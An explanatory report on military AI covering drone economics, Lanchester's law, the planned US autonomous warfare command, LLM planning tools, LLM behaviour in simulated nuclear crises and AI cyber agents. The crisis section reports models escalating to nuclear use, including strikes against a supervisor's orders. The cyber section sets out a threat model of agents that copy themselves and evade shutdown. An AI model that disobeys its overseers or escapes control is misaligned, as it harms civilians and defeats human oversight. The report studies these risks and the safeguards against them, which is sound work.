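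Cheap interceptors could therefore change the balance, and AI helps them too. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (late 2025), a Ukrainian developer predicted thousands of automated interceptor systems by the end of 2026, and a deputy defence minister said Ukraine was close to finishing one. The Hornet's maker also makes the Merops, an AI-powered interceptor that Ukrainian soldiers were training with in April.

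Protecting a road takes many people, even if the equipment is cheap. RSIS lists constant surveillance, mobile fire teams and nets along entire highways as defences, and notes that FPV drones have flown in through holes in the nets. Suppose a team of four can cover two kilometres and teams work in three shifts a day. A 100-kilometre road would need 50 teams per shift, or 600 people in total. An attacker needs to find only one gap, and can switch to another road the next day.

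### When numbers beat quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much numbers should count in a battle where every machine can fire at every enemy machine. Let *A* and *B* be the number of machines on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rate at which each machine destroys enemy ones. Each side then shrinks in proportion to the size of the other:

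d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the fight, so the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² equals *bB*². This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more machines.

A force of 200 simple drones, each with a quality of 1, has a strength of 1 × 200², or 40,000. A force of 100 drones that are each four times as effective has a strength of 4 × 100², also 40,000, so the two sides are evenly matched. If the better drones were only three times as effective, the simple ones would win with 100 left.

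This means a drone that costs twice as much has to be four times as effective to be worth buying, because the same budget pays for half as many. One that costs ten times as much has to be a hundred times as effective.

But the law holds only under its assumptions. When they fail, the same 200 simple drones and 100 better ones of quality 4 can produce very different results.

| How they fight | Result |
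|---|---|
| All 200 simple drones engage all 100 better ones at once | Neither side wins |
| The 200 arrive in two separate groups of 100 | The better side wins with about 71 left |
| Jamming disables half the simple drones beforehand | The better side wins with about 87 left |
| The drones meet one at a time | The better side wins with about 50 left |

The second row supports using swarms, since drones that arrive in separate groups lose the advantage of their numbers. The last row follows a different rule, in which strength is quality times number rather than quality times number squared. That rule also applies when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, because a bigger force then gives the enemy more to hit.

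The square law fits one-way attack drones badly because it assumes that survivors keep firing, and each of these drones can attack only once. A planner should instead work out how many drones will get through. If a base can shoot down 50 drones before it has to reload, a raid of 60 gets 10 through, while two raids of 30, with time to reload in between, get none through. Numbers and timing still matter, but doubling the raid from 60 to 120 adds at most 60 hits. The law also leaves out supply, terrain, reinforcements and commanders who retreat, so it predicts particular battles poorly, though it is still a good reason not to overspend on quality.

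### Who gains

Cheap drones could help weaker states catch up or add to the leading powers' advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz argued that which happens depends largely on where the technology comes from. If military AI builds on commercial products, it spreads quickly, the first country to adopt it soon loses its lead, and rivals with weapons of similar quality may compete on quantity again. If the important systems come from secret military research and have no civilian counterpart, the powers that can afford that research keep their advantage for longer.

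For drones, the evidence so far favours the first scenario. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a commercial Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also reports that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but that it is available there through resale markets. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia lags in frontier models, partly because its invasions isolated its researchers and drove talent abroad, but has become a leader in narrow military uses of AI by investing in them. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew into a wall, so it is weak evidence of Russian leadership, but it does show that a country can field self-targeting weapons without a leading AI company.

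Combat data is harder to buy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI research centre, told Reuters that the side with more data and a better understanding of it will gain the advantage. Ukraine has years of combat footage and shares some of it with allied countries so that they can train their software. A small state at peace has nothing comparable and would depend on a supplier, as Ukraine depends on an American company for the Hornet.

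Scharre thinks the economics of drones help smaller groups relatively more than larger ones, and he expects others to copy the Black Sea tactics. He is unsure whether this will cause more wars. Governments can count an enemy's ships but cannot easily compare two swarming algorithms, so they may misjudge who would win. But better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene.

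Horowitz also thought wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia, were likely to benefit, because they can replace scarce soldiers with machines. That seems right for patrols and air defence, but less convincing for holding ground. Ukraine uses drones more than almost any other country, yet it is still short of front-line troops and is trying to ease the shortage with ground robots.

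Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier to show that militaries must also work out how to use a new technology. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but at first saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for battleships. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the Royal Navy. Horowitz warns that the United States, as the leading military power, could make the same mistake with AI.

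### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. The US command is supposed to reach initial operational capability, when it can begin basic work, by 1 October 2027.

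*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets the first deadlines for the new command. Project Agincourt, the team building the command, was to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December. It is due to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass one, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has, which would be quicker but easier for a successor to undo.

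The career deadline may matter more than the choice of commander. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz cites research showing that armed forces adopt new ways of fighting when they promote people who are good at them. He also notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has hesitated to invest in uncrewed aircraft. An officer who can reach the top only by flying a fighter has little reason to spend ten years on drones.

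A separate command can protect budgets and careers from that kind of resistance, but it could also keep drones away from the soldiers who need them. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won in France because it had learned to use them together. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Planners could track this through the price of each successful attack and each interception. They should also count how many ordinary infantry, artillery and supply units train with drones every month. If a battalion still has to request drones from another headquarters in October 2027, enemy drones could reach it before its own arrive.

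## Using language models for battle planning and crisis advice

Headquarters staff do most of the work of deciding where a drone battalion goes, what it should achieve and who will resupply it. Armed forces are now trying out large language models as assistants for this work. Researchers have also tested such models in the role of a national leader in a crisis, with more worrying results.

### How staff plan, and which steps software could take over

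Staff begin by working out what their superiors want and what stands in the way. They then draft several ways of doing the job, called courses of action, and test each one in a wargame against what the enemy might do. The commander picks one, and the staff turn it into an order that covers the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supplies and communications. Meanwhile, intelligence officers keep updating their picture of the terrain, weather and enemy.

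*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design for software that would do nearly all of this. A language model first reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and anything the order implies. If the order is to take a hill, for example, the software should infer that the unit must also secure the road to it. Other models process drone video, radio messages and sensor readings, and the software combines the results on one map.

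The next step is to estimate where undetected enemy units are and add them to the map. Engineers train a model on the enemy's doctrine, such as placing command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. The model compares this doctrine with the terrain and confirmed sightings to estimate the missing positions. The map shows confirmed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The software then generates courses of action, wargames each against the enemy's most likely move, and ranks them by chance of success, expected losses and reliability. The commander sees the ranking and the reasons for it.

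Park and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. They think the first step needs the most precision, because misreading the mission spoils every plan that follows. Another weakness is wargaming against only the most likely enemy move, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Enemy move | Likelihood | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the ridge | 60% | 90% | 70% |
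| Counter-attacks along the road | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall | | 62% | 70% |

The software would recommend plan A, although plan B is more likely to work. An enemy that expects this kind of software also has a reason to depart from its own doctrine.

The Pentagon's closest known counterpart is Thunderforge. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, awarded the project in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. The team is to build a prototype that reads large amounts of operational data, drafts plans and orders, and automatically wargames courses of action. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to get it first, followed by the other combatant commands. Drinkall classes both Thunderforge and the Maven targeting system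 as tools that influence decisions by suggesting courses of action, rather than only gathering and displaying information.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a more general service that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, for research and drafting. An officer could also use one to sketch a course of action, so a rule that covers only purpose-built planning tools would miss some of the planning that staff do with AI.

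### How the machines compare with human planners

The best public evidence comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments. The second, DASH 2, covered only the narrow task of matching the best available weapon to each target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy.

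Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than anyone can use. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, a rate at which 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would not work, though a single adjustment would have raised it to more than 90 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a general said the software was about 400 times faster than staff but that some of its plans would fail. Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

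In the autumn of 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. US, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

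Several features of the test favoured the AI tools. The 97 percent figure is for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent figure is for typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The winning tool's developers had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use.

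The problems were new to the tools too, and staff in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress. Everyone received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons data. People forgot or misremembered parts, while the best tools retained everything. The tools would probably have the same advantage in a real headquarters if somebody prepared the data. The 48 percent figure is a poor guide to how well experienced planners would do on a problem they had trained for.

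The test did not establish whether the machines' plans were better than other workable plans, so a workable plan may still be a bad one. Organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. For now, the tools may be most useful for producing such starting points.

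In September, Henley (2026) described a later two-week DASH experiment in which a crew led by a Space Force member worked alongside Air Force battle managers and software developers. A better comparison would have experienced staff work on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, with and without the tools, and have graders pick the best plans without knowing which came from software.

### How models act in simulated crises

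In a crisis, leaders must decide how much to risk for a goal, and early experiments suggested that language models risk a lot. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision-makers for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

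The most alarming recent results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

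At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. The other side backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

Some of this escalation came from the simulation's rules, which occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases the model had chosen a less aggressive move and a simulated accident escalated it. The scenarios also encouraged players to take risks, for instance by stating that a rising power might not get another opportunity.

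*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint in a much larger test. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and wording in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, but threatened nuclear force 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

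The two results differ partly because Payne counts games in which an event happened at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47 percent of games. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the setting, in which each side reacts to the other and the game has a winner. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to single questions but used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games.

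Drinkall tested whether language models follow the laws of war by running 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He measured how often they attacked civilian or dual-use targets and scored each action for the civilian casualties it would cause. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, almost four times as many as Gemini 2.5, which chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

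Newer models do better, but they still vary widely. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 percent of the points where a legal limit applied, compared with 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the small model to make it run faster cut its score to 7.5 percent. Front-line units with poor communications would be the most likely to need a small, compressed model.

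Most violations happened because the model missed a legal limit, such as a hospital's protected status. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union, so refusing to answer was not a sign of legal care. Three of the tested models also served as judges, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the ranking among the best models may be less reliable than the gap between large and small ones.

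### Whether a game predicts advice

A model playing a leader has to make a move, while one acting as an adviser can ask for more information, recommend waiting or suggest an unlisted compromise. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed list of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models picked it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. In arms control, every model that picked it proposed cooperation with conditions. So a model whose multiple-choice answers seem to oppose an arms agreement might advise a leader to negotiate one.

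Games can also make models look more moderate than they would be in a war. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, with little of the threat-making that Payne saw. Models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Agreement with students doesn't measure the quality of advice, but the drop suggests that a model's first answer is weak evidence of how it will respond as a crisis develops.

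In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, nuclear-policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between models provide data about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training data emphasizes escalation. Much of the classic writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on enemies believing it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

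This is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95 percent as a forecast for real crises. But someone choosing an AI adviser does need data about models. Games are most useful for exposing failures that a designer can then look for in the real system, with its own instructions, documents and tools. One such failure is inconsistency, which matters whether the model plays or advises, and which a staff officer who asks only once would not notice. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, only 43 percent of prompts got the same answer in all five runs. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

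The wording of the question also matters, though less than the situation it describes. In the same study, adding sentences that described the state's survival as at stake and a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share of nuclear threats and use by at most 8.3 percentage points. The increase was significant in three of the eight models. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

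Deadlines may be more dangerous. GPT-5.2 lost all four of Payne's open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who tests a crisis adviser only without deadlines could approve a model that behaves very differently when time is short.

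### Whether data can supply judgement

Some scholars see a more basic problem than inconsistent answers. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI succeeds in business where stable institutions provide good data and settled goals, and that war tends to undermine both. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that commanders reason by finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, whereas machine learning generalises from past cases. In their view, more data and computing power cannot make machine learning reason as commanders do.

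Hunter and Bowen's argument looks weaker when applied to recent models. The models in Payne's games formed theories about their opponents' beliefs and often predicted their moves well, but they also made serious mistakes. In one game, Gemini recognized that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted restraint, and the opponent struck. Human commanders have made the same mistake, so this is evidence that models can be wrong, not that they cannot reason about new situations.

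The point about aims is harder to answer. Suppose one plan has an 80 percent chance of taking a town, with 300 expected casualties, and another has a 70 percent chance, with 100. Records of earlier battles could make all four estimates more accurate. But whether a chance of success ten percentage points higher is worth 200 more casualties depends on why the town is needed and what the government will accept, which those records can't settle.

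Supporters of these tools can reply that a model doesn't need to make that decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models would read reports, check fuel and ammunition, draft orders and point out gaps, while the commander would set the aim. Panda and Reddie support a similar division of labour in wargames, where models could write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's likely responses and analyse notes afterwards, but people would still play.

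That reply is convincing for checking fuel but less so for ranking plans. A program that combines the chance of success and expected losses into one score has to give each a weight, and whoever sets the weights partly decides how many losses the town is worth. A commander can keep that decision by setting the weights personally or, better, by asking for the separate estimates without a ranking. The staff should also ask which plans the software discarded, because otherwise the commander won't be able to consider them.

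### Checks a commander can use

Before anyone opens the planning tool, the commander should write down the aim, the acceptable losses and what would justify stopping. Staff are then more likely to notice if the aim changes in a polished draft. They can then ask the model the same question at least five times, changing the order of the options each time. They should also try it without the deadline and with an invitation to reject every option. If the answers differ, they should treat the question as open rather than pick the most common answer.

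Asking several models the same question can catch errors that asking one model repeatedly does not. If three models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if they all make the same errors. Models that have learned from similar texts probably fall between these two cases. Staff therefore gain more from investigating why two models disagree than from counting votes, and agreement among models should not replace a legal review.

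A red team, a group whose job is to find weaknesses in the plan, should come from outside the staff who wrote it. It needs the original intelligence as well as the model's summary, because omissions are hard to spot from the summary alone. Its members should play out the enemy's two most likely moves and assume that some of the units with dashed outlines on the map, which mark suspected positions, are somewhere else. They can use a model too, preferably a different one. A battalion with ten minutes to plan cannot do all this, but one officer can still spend three of those minutes arguing the enemy's side.

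Finally, the person who approves the plan should record their reasons in their own words, along with the model's version, the prompts and the main alternative. Three sentences may be enough to say what the plan is for, why it is better than the alternative, and what new information would change the decision. If an officer's only reason is that the software ranked the plan first, the commander should send the plan back.

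## Preparing for AI in cyber operations

In cyber operations, which spy on, disrupt or defend computer systems, the software that drafts a plan could also execute it, whereas a plan for physical combat needs people, trucks and aircraft to carry it out. This is one reason to expect armed forces to adopt AI faster in cyber operations than in physical combat.

### Why adoption may be fastest here

Cyber operators already do all their work on computers. Network traffic arrives in standard formats, so their software doesn't have to recognise things like a muddy truck in bad light. Once a force has a working agent, an AI system that plans and takes steps by itself, it can make copies for little more than the cost of the computers that run them, because the copies need no fuel, ammunition or spare parts.

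Agents could also replace skilled hackers, who are scarce. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as operators used up what they had prepared. According to the article, agents able to do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months could be feasible before 2030.

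US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027 (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

Adopting AI quickly does not guarantee quick results. Small Wars Journal reports that the Russian hacking group Sandworm spent months studying substation control systems before one attack on Ukraine's power grid. The group then cut the power as missiles struck. An AI agent might shorten that study, but running a thousand copies of the agent would not help if none could get into the network.

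### Evidence from war

The best-documented use of an AI agent by a state was for spying, outside any declared war. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets worldwide. According to Just Security, the group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

The evidence from actual wars is much more limited. An Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. That was a wartime use of AI, but the group may have been looking for ships rather than hacking them. US forces used cyber operations to support their attacks in Iran and Venezuela, but public accounts do not establish what AI contributed. Researchers have also found AI in use at every stage of real intrusions, according to DiMolfetta's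 *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026), though this finding covers hackers in general rather than wartime operations specifically.

Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what customers do with their models but not what an army runs on its own computers. The public record therefore probably misses the most advanced military programs. Planners should also expect cyber operations to outlast a ceasefire. One US official called them "definitely part of warfare that keeps going" after a preliminary peace deal with Iran (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*).

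### Dubber and Lazar's warning

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that armed forces could cause a catastrophe with AI well short of superintelligence. They are concerned with agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human control.

The case for planning before superhuman AI starts from existing tools. AI already helps with each stage of a cyberattack, though it is weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. Most of the remaining work is to join the tools into one reliable system, which is far easier than building a superintelligence.

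States also have reason to aim such a system at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut them off is a way to coerce an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government. Governments that fear falling behind would be tempted to deploy agents before testing them properly.

A drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel, but an AI agent that had copied itself onto machines in many countries could keep going after defenders shut down some of them. The defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar think that removing the agent completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

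The first step looks stronger now than when Dubber and Lazar published it in June 2025. Just Security reports that AI models scored near zero on expert-level hacking tests until the middle of that year and reached 60 percent by late autumn. There is much less evidence for the step about copying. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a model across distant machines is slow and hard to coordinate, and they expect this ability to lag by a few years. A copy also needs powerful processors to run, and their owners may notice someone else using them.

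Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. One is that agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, particularly when an enemy tries to deceive them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that two simple self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Those programs are good evidence that simple software can do great harm, but they don't show that a complicated agent could survive for long. Elsewhere in the paper, the two also caution that success in tidy hacking contests is weak evidence of how agents would perform on real networks, which are messy.

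Another objection is that defenders would notice large models as they moved. Dubber and Lazar reply that large companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time. This is a fair reply about moving the model, but it is less convincing about running it undetected for months.

Finally, states could ban these agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because the agents are cheap and deniable, and because showing one to an inspector reveals the flaw it exploits. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. However, governments could agree to a ban and still fund defence.

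They first propose keeping such agents away from criminals and proxy groups, and being more cautious about publishing research that would help build one. They also want research into software that detects unusual activity in power and water systems, and into decoys that trap an agent. Operators should divide their networks so that one break-in can't reach everything, keep offline records, and be able to run essential equipment by hand.

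As Dubber and Lazar say, much of this is old advice that operators have neglected because of the cost. The advice is also the most convincing part of the paper, because it doesn't depend on the argument about copying. For example, a waterworks that staff can run by hand is also better protected against ordinary criminals.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Most cyberattacks exploit software flaws, and AI has made these much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

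Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of this year's flaws, or about 1.4 percent. That share has stayed steady, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total number of flaws. Google, which counts far fewer, found 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a yearly pace about two-thirds higher (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Both counts omit undetected attacks, which intelligence agencies prefer.

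The flaws that AI finds seem to be about as dangerous as others. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

The best public data on fixes come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April to find flaws in important software. The figures below are for 2 November and cover only open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

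| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's wider count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lowest count of fixes and reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that the wider count includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. Even by that count, maintainers have fixed only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. These figures leave out repairs that companies make to their own products with the same AI.

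People can't review possible security flaws as fast as AI finds them. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It has since sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

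AI can also write fixes for software flaws. In a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, AI agents found and fixed real flaws faster than human teams in some cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. Someone still has to check that each fix doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it.

### What the gap means for hospitals, power grids and armies

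That last step is slow. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If these figures are comparable, a typical organisation used to install the fix about a month before the first attack and now installs it about ten days after it. The median may have fallen partly because so many of the flaws are new. Some attacks come much sooner, and Google saw hackers use one flaw, which an AI agent had discovered, within four days of its disclosure.

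Hospitals and power companies are in a worse position than most because they can't switch off a ventilator or a substation for every software update, and they have fewer specialists than a bank or a ministry. The American Security Project's *Cloud of War* concludes that infrastructure operators are falling far behind on AI but that defenders can still win if they act quickly.

Defenders don't need to fix everything. Suppose 1,000 of this year's flaws affect a hospital's equipment and its staff have time to fix 500. At the overall rate, attackers will use about 14 of the 1,000. If the staff choose at random, they will leave about seven of those 14 open. If they start with flaws that attackers already use, on machines that can be reached from the internet, they could close most of the 14 early. Since June, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has required federal agencies to set priorities this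 way. In the worst cases, agencies must install the fix within three days and check whether an intruder is already inside.

An armed force should apply the same rule to its own systems and to the civilian ports, railways and power companies it depends on. A brigade with fully updated computers still can't deploy if the railway's signals fail. The civilian operators may not be able to meet a three-day deadline, so the force could lend them specialists and rehearse moving without their services.

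Armed forces also look for software flaws to use in attacks. When they find one, they can report it so that everyone gets a fix, or keep it secret as a weapon. AI weakens the case for secrecy, because rivals with similar tools are likely to find the same flaw. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Some may be repeated reports of the same flaw from one scan, but VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it. If a force keeps secret a flaw in software its own hospitals use, those hospitals remain vulnerable to any enemy that also finds it.

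### Attribution and harm beyond the target

Attribution, or working out who is behind a cyberattack, was already difficult. Anthropic could detect the Chinese group because the group used Anthropic's product. If hackers run a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of it.

The AI model used in a cyber operation may also lead investigators to blame the wrong country. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the command was building systems that would work even if its operators wanted to use an open-source Chinese model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). If an American operation left such a model in an Iranian network, an investigator who found it might blame China.

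Planners should therefore decide before a crisis how much evidence each response requires. Blocking suspicious traffic requires little, because the defender can quickly undo a mistake. Disabling the computer that the attack came from requires much more, since it may belong to a hospital that the attackers hacked. An automatic counterattack on the wrong country could also start a clash that neither government intended.

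The harm from a cyberattack can spread even when a force correctly identifies its enemy. NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine and hit companies around the world. An AI agent that chooses its next target could be more selective than NotPetya, which spread indiscriminately, but it could also get into systems that a simple program could not. Military and civilian users often share power lines, data centres and software suppliers, so a commander has to trace those links before judging whether an attack is proportionate.

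Novotny told Axios that operators know in advance about hospitals and schools. A list of protected sites is a good start, but a hospital can also lose its records when an attack hits the company that stores them. The list can also go out of date, as the US military's record of the school in Minab did.

### What a force can test before use

Novotny also said that the command checks that a model does what it is supposed to do, and that the command would never release a tool without a human in the loop. Testers can do part of this checking on a copy of the target's network. They can connect a fake hospital to it and see whether the agent leaves the hospital alone. They can also check that the agent stops on command and at the set time, and that it doesn't copy itself.

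If an agent stays within its limits in all 300 test runs, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would exceed them in no more than about 1 percent of similar runs. If the force then uses it 1,000 times, the agent could still exceed its limits about ten times, and once might be enough to cause a disaster. Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, so the tests themselves need to be cut off from the internet.

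Tests on a copy reveal little about connections the force doesn't know exist, and they can't establish how the agent will behave when enemy defenders try to deceive it or take it over. For those cases, the force needs limits that hold even if the agent misbehaves. It can keep the model on its own computers, so that switching them off ends the operation, and use separate software to block every address outside an approved list. But the agent will then stop working if the enemy cuts the connection, much as a remotely piloted drone does under jamming. That drawback is usually worth accepting for an agent that could black out a city.

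Just Security recommends that high-risk operations with the most capable agents require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, as US covert actions do. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 doesn't impose these requirements on cyber operations, because it exempts cyber capabilities from the senior review that autonomous weapons need. Until that changes, a commander could require the same review for any agent that can copy itself or choose new targets.

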